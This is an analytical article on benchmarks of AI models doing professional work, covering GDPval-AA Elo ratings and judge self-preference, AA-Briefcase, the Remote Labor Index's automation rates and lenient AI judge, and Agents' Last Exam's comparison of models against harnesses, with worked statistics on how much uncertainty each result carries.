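The intervals may also be too narrow. Artificial Analysis calculates them with a "sandwich estimator", which computes standard errors in a way that relies less on the rating model being exactly right. But each model has produced only one set of files for each task, and, as with GDPval's human grades, judging the same files again doesn't add new tasks. The intervals account for this repeated judging only if the calculation groups the comparisons by task. Even then, they can't reflect how much a model's results would vary between attempts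 at the same task.

### From Claude Opus 5 to Claude Opus 5.5

The November table also includes maximum-effort ratings, on the same scale, for two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 (released in July) and Claude Opus 5.5 (released in September). The newer model leads by 136 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of about 69%. The margin of error is about 32 points, so the win rate could be anywhere from 65% to 72%, but chance can't explain the whole improvement. OpenAI's GDPval tables don't allow this kind of direct comparison between successive Claude models.

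A model's effort setting can change its rating as much as a new release does. Claude Fable 5.2 has a rating of 1830 at maximum effort and 1753 at the "xhigh" setting, a difference of 77 points. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, has a rating of 1767 at maximum effort, 63 points below the new version at the same setting. Comparing Fable 5.1 at maximum effort with Fable 5.2 at xhigh would show a 14-point decline. Tracking progress across releases therefore requires using the same effort setting for every model, or at least each model's highest setting.

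Model names can also be misleading. The anchor, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, is rated 1600, but a version labelled "1017" is in eleventh place at 1746. By the formula, that version should beat the anchor 70% of the time.

### Why a January rating has no place in a November table

GDPval-AA has changed a lot in its first year.

| Version | Introduced | Judges | Turn limit | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | December 2025 | One Gemini model | 100 | Original scale |
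| v2 | June 2026 | Panel of three models | 250 | Human professionals at 1000 |
| v2.1 | September 2026 | Panel of three models | 250 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600, fitted with Crowd-BT |

GPT-5.2 led an early version of the leaderboard with 1428, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 1399 and the open model GLM-4.7 at 1185, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, a DeepLearning.AI article about the index's January 2026 update. These scores are on a different scale from Claude Opus 5.5's 1866, so the 438-point difference between Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2 does not translate into a 93% expected win rate.

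The June update shows how large the difference between versions can be. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced v2, it published ratings of 1638 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1531 for GPT-5.5. Less than two weeks earlier, the models' v1 ratings had been 1890 and 1769. The ratings fell by 252 and 238 points because the scale, judges and working conditions had changed, not because either model had become worse. The gap between the two models narrowed only slightly, from 121 points to 107, and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed ahead.

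Adding or subtracting about 245 points doesn't solve the problem, because ratings also drift within a version. GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort had 1777 points on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard of 29 April and 1769 on 3 June. On the original scale, Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 1399 in January to 1452 in July. Under v2, Claude Fable 5 fell from 1818 at the June launch to about 1756 in July. A model's rating can change without a new attempt at any task, because every new competitor and vote goes into the same calculation. Artificial Analysis also replaced the v1 judge, Gemini 3 Pro, with Gemini 3.1 Pro after Google withdrew the older model, and adjusted ratings to allow for rare failures of the virtual computers.

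Artificial Analysis (2026) changed how it sampled comparisons in September, when it announced another update to its index. It also re-anchored the v2 scale so that ratings would shift less as new models were added. It then updated the panel of judges and introduced Crowd-BT, which changed the ratings again. Comparing GPT-5.2 with Claude Opus 5.5 requires a v2.1 rating for both, preferably from the same day.

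The order of models within one leaderboard is more useful than their scores, and in April GDPval-AA's order matched OpenAI's. GPT-5.5 led Claude Opus 4.7 by 24 points on GDPval-AA, which means it would be expected to win about 53% of comparisons between them. That month, OpenAI reported win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. Both leads are small enough to be due to chance, but a tester that made neither model got a similar result, so there is less reason to suspect that OpenAI's set-up explains GPT-5.5's lead.

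### Judges made by the companies they judge

An AI judge might give higher marks to work from its own model or from other models by the same developer, which researchers call self-preference. Removing names from the files doesn't prevent this, because it can happen without the judge recognising the author. If the judge and the model being judged had similar training, the judge may give higher marks to memos of the length that model tends to write, or to slides with the amount of content it tends to include.

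In v1, one Gemini model judged every comparison. The notes to *Artificial Analysis*, a podcast interview with the company's founders, George Cameron and Micah Hill-Smith, report that extensive testing found no self-preference. The early rankings are weak evidence for the same conclusion. GPT-5.2 came first, and *Gemini Takes the Lead*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro trailed Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5 on GDPval-AA, but a biased judge can raise a model's rating without putting it first.

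In June, a panel of three judges replaced the single judge. In v2.1 the judges are Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Artificial Analysis picks one of them for each comparison, so each judge's preferences affect only a share of the votes.

Suppose two models are equally good, but a judge favours its own developer's model by 10 percentage points. If that judge decides every comparison, the favoured model wins 60% of the time and gains about 70 rating points. If the judge decides one comparison in three, the model wins about 53% of the time and gains about 23 points. The panel therefore removes about two-thirds of the advantage, but the remaining 23 points are still more than twice Claude Opus 5.5's lead over Muse Wonder Full.

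The panel also doesn't represent developers equally. In a match between Claude and Gemini, each model has one related judge, so similar biases would cancel out. Meta, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek have no related judge, so they are at a disadvantage against Anthropic, OpenAI and Google if all three judges have some self-preference. No one has published a figure for the size of this effect in GDPval-AA, so the bias in the calculation is only an illustration. Artificial Analysis did check a panel for self-preference in a separate benchmark of legal work and found "minimal bias". That panel had three different models and marked work against fixed criteria, which leave less room for taste than a choice between two finished documents.

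Claude Opus 5 is both a judge and one of the models being judged. If it favours its own files over those of Claude Opus 5.5, the 136-point gap between the two models is smaller than it should be. If it favours all Claude models equally, that gap isn't affected, but both models' ratings are too high relative to Meta's.

One fix would be to exclude a judge from any comparison that includes its own developer's model. Each comparison has two submissions and the judges come from three developers, so at least one judge would always remain. Artificial Analysis could also publish each judge's ratings separately. Readers could then see, for example, whether Claude models do better with the Claude judge than with the other two, and by how much.

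Neither change would help with weaknesses that all three judges share. They might all reward length or polished layout more than a client would, or miss the same error in a spreadsheet. The Remote Labor Index, covered in the next section, found that an AI judge overstated the performance of newer models. Tasks with audio or video always go to Gemini 3.8 Flash instead of the panel, because that model can process those files directly.

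The v2 scale, which put human professionals at 1000, allows a rough check on the judges. GPT-5.5 scored 1531 at xhigh effort, so by the Elo formula it should beat the professional about 96% of the time. OpenAI reported a rate of 84.9% for the same model at the same effort, even counting every tie as a win. That rate would put GPT-5.5 about 300 Elo points above the professional, not 531.

The AI judges may have been more generous than OpenAI's graders. The harness was also different, and the formula may be unreliable over such a wide gap. Whatever the cause, a v2 rating above 1000 was not good evidence of how often clients would choose the model's work over a professional's. The v2.1 scale uses an AI model as the anchor, so its ratings no longer have a human reference point.

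### What "Default Fallback" does to a score

Most of the Claude rows in the November table are labeled "Default Fallback", which the leaderboard doesn't define. The top entry in the June results was "Claude Fable 5 (with Opus 4.8 fallback)", so the label probably means that requests blocked by one model's safeguards go to another model instead of being refused. Developers put these safeguards around their most capable models to block some requests, for example about biology or hacking. If the label means this, the rating belongs to a combination of models, and the row names only the main one.

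The effect depends on how often the fallback is used. GDPval consists mostly of office work, which should rarely trigger safeguards, though it includes tasks for pharmacists, nurses and police supervisors. For example, if a model that normally wins half its comparisons refuses 5% of the tasks and loses every comparison on them, its win rate falls to 47.5%, which lowers its score by about 17 points. A fallback that produces good work could recover most of those points. A 17-point drop is small, but it is larger than the gaps between the top three models.

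The row for Claude Opus 5 doesn't have the label, so it may have been tested under different conditions from Claude Opus 5.5. Such a difference can't explain much of the 136-point improvement. If the two models were equally good and refusals caused the whole gap, Claude Opus 5 would have had to refuse more than a third of the tasks.

A buyer will usually want the rating to include the fallback, because a customer who sends the same request would presumably get the same fallback. A researcher assessing how capable one model is needs to know how many tasks the fallback worked on. Artificial Analysis could serve both by publishing that number next to the rating. In June buyers also had a more basic problem, because nobody could use the first-place model, Claude Fable 5.

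### AA-Briefcase

GDPval's prompts are public, so models could be trained on them, which would contaminate the results. Artificial Analysis responded by building its own benchmark, AA-Briefcase, and keeping the tasks, input files and marking criteria private. It gradually replaced GDPval-AA with AA-Briefcase in its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score. GDPval-AA made up 20% of the index in June 2026 and 10% in September, when Artificial Analysis added AA-Briefcase at 15%. Artificial Analysis removed GDPval-AA from the index in October but still runs it separately.

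AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks in four projects, each covering several weeks of work at a company. According to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), experts from companies including Google, McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group wrote the tasks. The projects come with nearly 2,000 source files, including exports of more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, and some of the files contradict each other. A model has to find the relevant facts and produce, for example, a financial model or a board presentation. It has 500 turns and no internet access, so dead links and hindsight from the web can't affect the results as they can in GDPval. Each task is a separate run. If a task depends on earlier work, every model gets the same standard version of that work, so an early mistake doesn't affect later tasks.

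Judges check each deliverable against a list of pass-or-fail criteria, and they compare pairs of deliverables on quality of analysis and on presentation. Artificial Analysis converts the checklist results into simulated head-to-head matches and combines them with both sets of comparisons into one Elo rating. A polished report with wrong numbers should therefore do worse than it might if judges only chose the better document. One panel of three models grades the checklist and another makes the paired comparisons, both with members from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. As in GDPval-AA, one judge makes each decision, and the same judge always handles a given checklist item.

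At the launch in June, Claude Fable 5 came first but met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. It also cost more than $31 per task, compared with about $0.04 for the cheapest model mentioned, DeepSeek V4 Flash. The strongest models on presentation viewed their own finished pages far more often than the others. Claude Fable 5 used the image viewer 21 times per task on average, while Gemini 3.1 Pro used it about once every ten tasks. GPT-5 produced better files on GDPval when OpenAI prompted it to make such checks, so a better prompt might also reduce Gemini's weakness in presentation.

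The two benchmarks rank models differently in ways that matter to a buyer. On 3 December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* ranked Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with 1811 and Claude Opus 5.5 second with 1796. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was level with Claude Opus 5.5 on GDPval-AA, was in twelfth place, 124 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. This gap could come from tuning for public tasks, a real weakness in searching through large collections of files, or the different grading, and the ratings alone can't separate these explanations. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Claude Opus 5 by similar margins on both benchmarks, 143 points on AA-Briefcase and 136 on GDPval-AA, so familiarity with GDPval's public prompts probably doesn't explain the improvement.

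The published intervals on AA-Briefcase are only about ±10 points, much narrower than on GDPval-AA, even though AA-Briefcase has fewer than half as many tasks. This is probably because each task has many checks and comparisons, which make the score on these 91 tasks more precise. But the tasks come from only four projects, which are too few to represent knowledge work in general.

To include AA-Briefcase in the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from a model's rating, divides by 2,000, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A 100-point lead in rating adds 0.75 points on the 100-point index. The company freezes the rating used in the index when it adds a model, so that adding later models doesn't change the totals of earlier ones. Raschka points out in *aa intelligence index* that the rating on the benchmark's own page can keep changing, so the two may no longer match.

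Freezing ratings keeps the index stable, but it can also keep a rating in the index after later evidence has corrected it. GDPval-AA had the same arrangement while it was part of the index. If Artificial Analysis froze Claude Fable 5 at its launch rating of 1818, the index still included the 62 points that the model had lost on the leaderboard by July. GDPval-AA had a 20% weight, so those 62 points were worth 0.6 index points. At the time, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were one index point apart.

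## The Remote Labor Index: paid freelance projects judged by people

In the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators decide whether a client would accept a model's work in place of a professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects where they decide the client would. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026. The paper is from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit that built the index with the data company Scale AI. Over those months the models also got more time, money and software, and a second AI to criticise their work, so the sixfold rise is not due to better models alone.

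### Projects that clients had paid for

Most of the projects come from Upwork, where Mazeika and colleagues hired 358 experienced freelancers and paid an average of $41 for each example of past work. The freelancers supplied 550 projects, of which the team kept 207. The team found 33 more in work posted online and bought or commissioned 7 unusual ones. These counts add up to 247, but the index has 240 projects, so the team presumably removed a few later.

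The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including video and animation, computer-aided design (CAD), architecture, audio and game development. In one project, a professional spent 60 hours making 3D models and five short animations of a new set of earbuds, based on a few pictures. In another, a professional spent 22 hours making three bathroom designs and six furniture layouts for an apartment.

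The projects took an average of 29 hours, but a few very long ones raise that figure. The median is 11.5 hours, and the longest project took 450. Prices are also skewed, with an average of $633 and a median of $200. The professionals reported both hours and prices themselves, and hours are available for only 84% of the projects. Brand and Burnham find the hours somewhat realistic because they correlate well with the prices. The correlation is modest support, since the same person usually supplied both numbers.

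The automation rate applies only to the kinds of freelance work included in the index, not to all freelance work. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing and related categories because AI could already complete many of those projects, and including them would probably have raised every model's score. They also left out work that depends on dealing with people, which may have made scores higher than they would otherwise have been.

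### Would a reasonable client accept it?

Three evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would reject it, accept it, or accept it and find it better than the professional's. The majority decides, and both kinds of acceptance count towards the automation rate.

These evaluators know which deliverable is the professional's, whereas GDPval's graders see unlabelled files. Their training also covers typical AI faults, such as nonsensical text in images. Both may make them stricter with AI work, though this should affect all the models similarly. The instructions also encourage some leniency, because they allow the AI's deliverable the same minor flaws and omissions as the professional's. Evaluations took 11.4 minutes on average, compared with more than an hour for GDPval. Many AI deliverables had obvious errors, and an evaluator who found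 a fatal one could stop evaluating.

Evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval. Most of the 94.4% could be chance, as with GDPval's weakest models. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of deliverables would agree 94% of the time.

The team's own checks are better evidence. The team reviewed every acceptance at launch, which guards against inflated scores. Two of the researchers also rechecked 50 comparisons and found no AI work that evaluators had wrongly rejected. But with only 50 checks, the true rate of wrongful rejection could still be as high as 5.8%. That would mean 14 wrongly rejected projects out of 240, more than twice as many as the best agent completed at launch.

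### A first ranking decided by a handful of projects

The table gives the launch scores as counts, which are easier to judge, along with the prices of the completed projects and the Elo ratings from a separate set of comparisons.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects completed | Value of those projects | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 | $1,720 | 509 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 5 | $858 | 468 |
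| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 5 | $1,280 | 441 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 4 | $1,180 | 436 |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | 3 | $520 | 454 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 2 | $210 | 411 |

Even the gap between first and last place could be luck. Manus, a ready-made agent product, completed four more projects than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Suppose, most favourably to Manus, that it completed both projects Gemini did and four others. If the two agents were equally good, either would have been equally likely to complete each of those four, and one agent would complete all four by chance one time in eight.

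The harness also had an effect of this size. GPT-5 completed four projects when it worked through a command line and two when it used a computer by looking at screenshots and clicking. The team reported the higher score. They also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 extra instructions to inspect its files by screenshot, based on advice from that model's early users. The other agents didn't get these instructions, which resemble the ones that improved GPT-5's results on GDPval.

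Elo ratings use more of the evidence because they include failed projects. Evaluators compare two AI deliverables and decide which is closer to what the client would accept, or which is better if both are acceptable. The scale sets the human professionals at 1000. Manus's 98-point lead over Gemini implies that evaluators will prefer its work about 64% of the time. These ratings are also imprecise, since a typical pair of agents was compared on only 25 projects, but they can reflect improvement in work that still fails, such as an animation that goes from terrible to poor. The July 2026 announcement gives only automation rates.

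Ranking by dollar value would change the order again. The four projects GPT-5 completed were worth more than the five Grok 4 completed. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these made up only 1.2% of the total value of $143,991, because a few expensive projects account for much of that total.

Both the paper and Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, describe the scores as coming from the 230 private projects. But the 2.5% launch rate matches 6 projects out of 240, whereas 6 out of 230 would be 2.6%. The other launch rates also match whole numbers of projects out of 240, so the scores seem to include the ten public projects. Later models could have trained on those ten, and ten successes would be enough to change most of the rankings. There is no evidence that this happened, but reporting the ten separately would remove the doubt.

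### From 6 projects to 38

Progress was slow at first. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 10 completed projects (4.17%), one more than Claude Opus 4.5. Manus 1.6 Max had completed 7, GPT-5.2 6, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 3, one more than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The July 2026 results were much higher. GPT-5.5 reached 6.25% (15 projects), Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.33% (20) and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% (38).

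On 6 July, Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, reported an earlier score of 16.1% for Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators could assess only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22 projects, its rate would have been 14.6%. Both percentages are consistent with 35 completed projects (35/218 and 35/240).

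The newer figure, 15.8%, matches 38 accepted projects out of 240. The team probably assessed the other 22 projects later and accepted three of them, although neither the Center for AI Safety nor Scale Labs explains the revision. The newer figure is better because it lets readers compare all three July models on the same projects.

Most of Fable 5's work was still unacceptable. In one project, the client wanted a model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier AI models, but the prongs holding the stone looked carelessly made on close inspection. None of the three Fable 5 deliverables shown in the announcement would have passed as finished work.

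Scale Labs' leaderboard has no results for models newer than Fable 5, so the index can't yet show whether the rise continued with models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

### What changed besides the models

The evaluators changed the working conditions in stages, and by July little of the original set-up remained. Claude Opus 4.5 had more time and software than the models tested at launch, and Claude Opus 4.6 ran in Claude Cowork, one of Anthropic's own products.

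| | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | One hour by default | 24 hours |
| Harness | Scale AI's computer-use harness, the open-source OpenHands, or the agent's own product | Claude Code for Anthropic's models, Codex CLI for OpenAI's, both with added computer use |
| Software | Little of the relevant software preinstalled | More than 30 professional programs, and a powerful graphics processor when a project needs one |
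| Review | No separate reviewer | A critic agent reviews the work and the model revises it |
| Spending limit per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |

The Center for AI Safety wants to measure what a model can achieve on a real commission, and a weak set-up would understate that. The center chose Claude Code and Codex because developers already use them for everyday work, and because the team then doesn't have to build its own harness for each model.

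The critic loop is there because models tend to overrate their own work. A second agent opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the result with the brief, as a demanding client would. The first agent then makes corrections until the critic accepts the work or the budget runs out. According to the center, this improves the results and helps a larger budget produce better work.

Spending at launch suggests why such a loop might matter. The average deliverable cost $2.34 to produce and no run reached $30, so a lack of money didn't stop the launch models. Some may have run out of time, but others probably ended their runs before the work was complete. About 36% of the launch deliverables that the team analysed were incomplete, including videos that lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes.

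Fable 5's larger budget makes its lead harder to interpret. The center set the limits so that most projects would finish without reaching them, and says Fable 5 needed a higher one because its tokens cost more. If they cost three times as much as Opus 4.8's, $150 buys Fable 5 as many tokens as $50 buys Opus 4.8. If they cost twice as much, Fable 5 could use 50% more tokens and go through more rounds of criticism. The announcement doesn't give the prices or the number of projects on which each model reached its limit. Running Opus 4.8 with $150 would show how much the extra money helps, and the center plans to study the effect of budget more carefully.

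If Fable 5 spent its full $150 limit on every project, each accepted deliverable would cost a buyer about $950 ($150 divided by its 15.8% success rate), more than the professionals' average price of $633. Actual spending was probably well below the limit, but the center hasn't published it.

Mazeika and colleagues do have a measure of cost savings, which they call autoflation:

1 − Σ min(cost(H), cost(AI)) / Σ cost(H)

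Here cost(H) is the professional's price and cost(AI) is the cost of the cheapest acceptable AI deliverable. If no AI deliverable is acceptable, the formula uses the professional's price and leaves out the money spent on failed attempts. This omission made little difference when an attempt cost $2.34, but it would make a large difference if attempts cost $50 or more and most failed.

Nobody appears to have rerun an older model under the July conditions. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, five of the six launch agents still have their original scores, and Grok 4 isn't listed. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore shows how much the best available combination of model and set-up improved, but not how much of the gain came from the model.

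The July results allow a partial answer. Fable 5 completed 32 more projects than Manus did at launch. Opus 4.8 completed 14 more than Manus, and that part of the rise could come from better models, better conditions or both. Fable 5 completed 18 more than Opus 4.8 with the same harness, time limit, software and critic loop. Apart from any effect of the budget, that difference must come from the models, though it might have been much smaller under the old one-hour limit.

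Rerunning Claude Sonnet 4.5 would help explain the first 14. At the July limit of $50 per project, the computing would cost at most $12,000. Three evaluators per project, working at the launch pace, would need about 137 hours. If Sonnet 4.5 rose from 5 projects to 15, most of the improvement up to Opus 4.8 would be due to the conditions, but if it stayed near 5, most would be due to the models.

Even the new set-up may limit what the models can do. Brand and Burnham pointed out that Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on the Linux computers used for the test, so models have to use less capable alternatives such as GIMP and FreeCAD. The July computers still run Linux and offer GIMP and FreeCAD.

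### Which gaps are larger than chance

The July set-up was similar enough for all three models that it makes sense to ask whether luck could explain their order. With 15 successes in 240 projects, GPT-5.5's standard error is

√(0.0625 × 0.9375 / 240) = 1.6 percentage points

Opus 4.8's is 1.8 points, which gives the difference between them a standard error of about 2.4. The gap is only 2.1 points. The same calculation for other pairs gives these results:

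| Comparison | Projects completed | Gap in points | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus and Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 and 10 | 1.7 | 1.6 | −1.5 to +4.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 | 10 and 20 | 4.2 | 2.2 | −0.1 to +8.5 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 and 20 | 2.1 | 2.4 | −2.6 to +6.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | 20 and 38 | 7.5 | 3.0 | +1.7 to +13.3 |

Only the last interval excludes zero. The change in leader from Manus to Opus 4.6 could be due to chance, and so could Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5. The evidence that Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.6 is stronger but falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and those two models also worked under different conditions.

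Pairing the results by project would be more precise, but the evaluators haven't published which projects each model completed. The best case for Opus 4.8 is that it completed all 15 projects that GPT-5.5 completed, plus 5 others. If the models were equally capable, all 5 unshared successes would belong to the same model 6.25% of the time, so even this result wouldn't meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

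The uncertainty in Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 would be greatest if the two models had completed entirely different projects. The standard error would then be 3.1 points and the interval would run from +1.4 to +13.6, which still excludes zero. The lead also remains statistically significant after a correction for comparing three models with each other. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the calculation can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of its larger budget.

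### An AI judge that accepted too much

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to automate it. Its AI judge was an agent that could open both deliverables in real programs, inspect them and decide whether a client would accept the AI's work. The team adjusted the judge's threshold until its overall acceptance rate on four earlier models (Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Manus 1.6 Max) matched the human rate of 3.3%, then tested it on two models not used in the adjustment.

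| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% (15 projects) | 17.9% (about 43) | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% (20 projects) | 18.8% (about 45) | 2.3 times |

Other reasonable thresholds gave similar overestimates. Human evaluators found that the two new models completed about twice as many projects on average as the four older ones, while the AI judge's results would have shown more than a fivefold increase.

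The center's explanation is that judging these projects takes the same computer skills that AI agents lack. In the apartment project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of the bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. An evaluator has to open the 3D file and look around to discover this, so one that can't use the software well may see only the picture.

The critic loop may have made the problem worse. The new models revised their work until an AI critic approved it, while the older models had no critic. If the critic and the judge miss the same faults, the loop would remove the faults the judge can detect and leave the rest, making the judge more lenient toward work from the improved harness. Testing the judge on new models without the critic loop would show whether this happened.

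The AI judge did better at ranking the models. Its Spearman correlation with the human results was 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. The center concludes that an AI judge is useful for tracking relative progress. That is reasonable for large differences between models, but the correlation is weaker evidence about small ones. If it covers the six models above, a judge that ranked the two new models ahead of the four older ones but ordered the models within each group at random would still average about 0.69. The AI judge also put the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 at about two projects, compared with five in the human results.

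This finding is also relevant to GDPval-AA, where AI judges compare two models' files. Leniency that helps all models equally cancels out in such comparisons, but if it grows as models produce more convincing files, it would make newer models seem further ahead than they are. The effect may be smaller in GDPval-AA because GDPval's office documents are easier to open and inspect than CAD files.

### Longer projects weren't harder

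The center grouped the projects by how long they took the professional. For GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, success rates were flat or rose slightly as human working time increased.

Whether a model can complete a project seems to depend more on the kind of work than on how long it would take a person. Models still fail at some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, but they can finish in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours.

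Only about 200 projects have a recorded time, which is too few to rule out a moderate decline. If Fable 5 succeeded equally often on the shorter and longer halves of these projects, the margin of error for the difference between the halves would be about 10 percentage points, which is large compared with its 15.8% success rate. The lines for the other two models add less evidence than they seem to, because all three models attempted the same projects.

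A flat line across the whole index could also hide declines within each type of work. Suppose longer projects are harder for AI in both animation and coding, but coding projects are longer and easier than animations. Combining the two could produce a flat line. Even Fable 5's 38 successes, spread over 23 categories, are too few to test this.

The center decided not to summarise its results as time horizons, METR's measure of the length of task a model can complete, because the method assumes that success falls as human working time rises. Its main measure is still the automation rate, so an accepted two-hour job counts as much as an accepted hundred-hour one.

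## Agents' Last Exam: how much the harness changes the score

The Remote Labor Index needs three people to judge each project, so rerunning it in a different harness is expensive. *Agents' Last Exam* uses code for most of its grading, so it could test many combinations of model and harness, changing one while keeping the other fixed. Changing the model moved the pass rate (the share of tasks completed in full) roughly three times as much as changing the harness. This ratio is not a general rule, because on other tests changing the harness has moved a model's score by from less than 1 to 37 percentage points.

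### Code graders and hidden references

The suite has 1,490 tasks in 55 subfields of non-physical work. More than 300 practitioners based them on projects they had completed. The tasks include turning a company's annual report into structured accounts, laying out a circuit board and calculating legal fees from a billing register. The agent, meaning a model together with its harness, has up to five hours to work on a virtual computer with the professional software the job needs.

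The reference answers are in a folder that the agent can't open. When the agent stops, a program compares its files with them. In one manufacturing task, the agent plans the path of a cutting tool. The grader gives a score of zero if the tool would collide with anything. Otherwise it simulates the cut, samples 10,000 points on the finished surface and calculates

score = 0.70 × (share of points within 0.3 mm) + 0.30 × (share of points within 2.0 mm)

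A part with 80% of its points within 0.3 mm and 95% within 2.0 mm scores 0.845. This partial credit raises the agent's average score but not its pass rate, because only full credit counts as a pass.

Code grades 93.2% of the published workflows. AI judges grade the rest, mostly images and video, by answering narrow yes-or-no questions such as whether a texture has obvious seams. Grading by code avoids the leniency of the Remote Labor Index's AI judge, and scores don't shift when a developer withdraws a judge model. But a program checks only what its writer thought to specify. A client might accept a part that narrowly misses the tolerance, or reject a workbook with the right numbers in an unreadable layout.

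Snorkel AI, a data company that helps fund the benchmark, hosts the leaderboard on its website. Its *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* says that a new set of public tasks comes out about every six months, with some private tasks becoming public and older public ones retiring, which limits contamination. The leaderboard lists a harness beside every model, so each row ranks the model and harness together.

### Changing one thing at a time

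The experiment used the 152 tasks that were public at the time and was reported in a paper first posted in June 2026 and revised in October. The harnesses included commercial products such as OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI, Cursor and Droid. They also included OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and ALE-Claw, a simplified version of it that the team wrote. The team gave every harness the same 14 tools for controlling a desktop, so that those built for typed commands could also use graphical programs.

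With the harness fixed to OpenClaw, pass rates ranged from 4.3% for Grok 4.3 to 21.1% for GPT-5.5, a spread of 16.8 points. With the model fixed to GPT-5.5, pass rates across five harnesses ranged from 19.1% in Droid to 24.0% in Codex, a spread of 4.9 points. With Claude Opus 4.7, they ranged across three harnesses from 13.2% in Claude Code to 20.4% in Cursor, a spread of 7.2 points.

Comparing the gaps between the highest and lowest scores exaggerates how much more the model matters than the harness, because a larger group usually has a wider range. The paper's main table lists 14 models in OpenClaw, including some weak ones, but only three to five harnesses for each fixed model. The standard deviation, which depends less on group size, is 4.9 points across the models, 1.9 across GPT-5.5's harnesses and 3.7 across Opus 4.7's. The model still matters more, but for Opus 4.7 the ratio of model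 spread to harness spread is about 1.3 to 1 instead of 3 to 1.

A buyer is also more likely to be choosing between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 than between GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. *Agents' Last Exam* tested both in four harnesses, and GPT-5.5 led in all of them, by 0.3 points in Cursor, 4.6 in ALE-Claw, 6.0 in OpenClaw and 6.3 (ten tasks) in Droid. Different effort settings may explain part of the variation. The archived leaderboard lists GPT-5.5 at medium effort in Cursor and at high effort in the other three, while Opus 4.7 ran at high effort in all four.

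The biggest harness effect in the paper's main table is for GPT-5.4, and it falls outside the team's comparison. The model passed 20.5% of the tasks in OpenClaw, 11.8% in ALE-Claw and 7.2% in Codex, although the same company makes Codex and GPT-5.4. This 13.3-point spread is almost as wide as the one between the best and worst models. The paper doesn't explain the result, but the Codex run cost about half as much as the OpenClaw run and used less than half as many tokens, so the agent may have run at a lower effort setting or stopped work too early.

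### The missing control

An agent that repeats the same tasks in the same harness will get different results on some of them. Liu and Han (2026) point out in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that most of the harness comparisons in Agents' Last Exam are single runs, so nobody knows how much of the 4.9 or 7.2 points comes from this variation.

One study measured the harness's effect using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. It ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness with a single command-line tool, and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harness changed a median of 13% of outcomes, and so did rerunning the same harness.

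Their figure allows a rough calculation. If a share f of n tasks changes outcome between two identical runs, and changes in both directions are equally likely, the standard deviation of one run's pass rate is

√( f / 2n )

With f = 0.13 and n = 152, this is 2.1 points. Five runs of one unchanged agent would differ by about 4.8 points from best to worst, on average, which is almost exactly the spread across GPT-5.5's five harnesses. The true f is probably lower, because agents fail most tasks in Agents' Last Exam and would fail the ones that are far too hard on every run. Even so, the GPT-5.5 comparison is weak evidence that those five harnesses perform differently. Opus 4.7's 7.2-point spread is harder to attribute to chance, since three runs of one unchanged agent would differ by about 3.5 points on average.

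On the larger part of SWE-bench Verified, Liu and Han ruled out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons between harnesses. Averaged over four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, although Claude Code sends the model far more instructions and has many more tools. Results on 400 spreadsheet tasks were similar. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed between 87.0% and 88.8% of tasks in its six runs, two in each harness.

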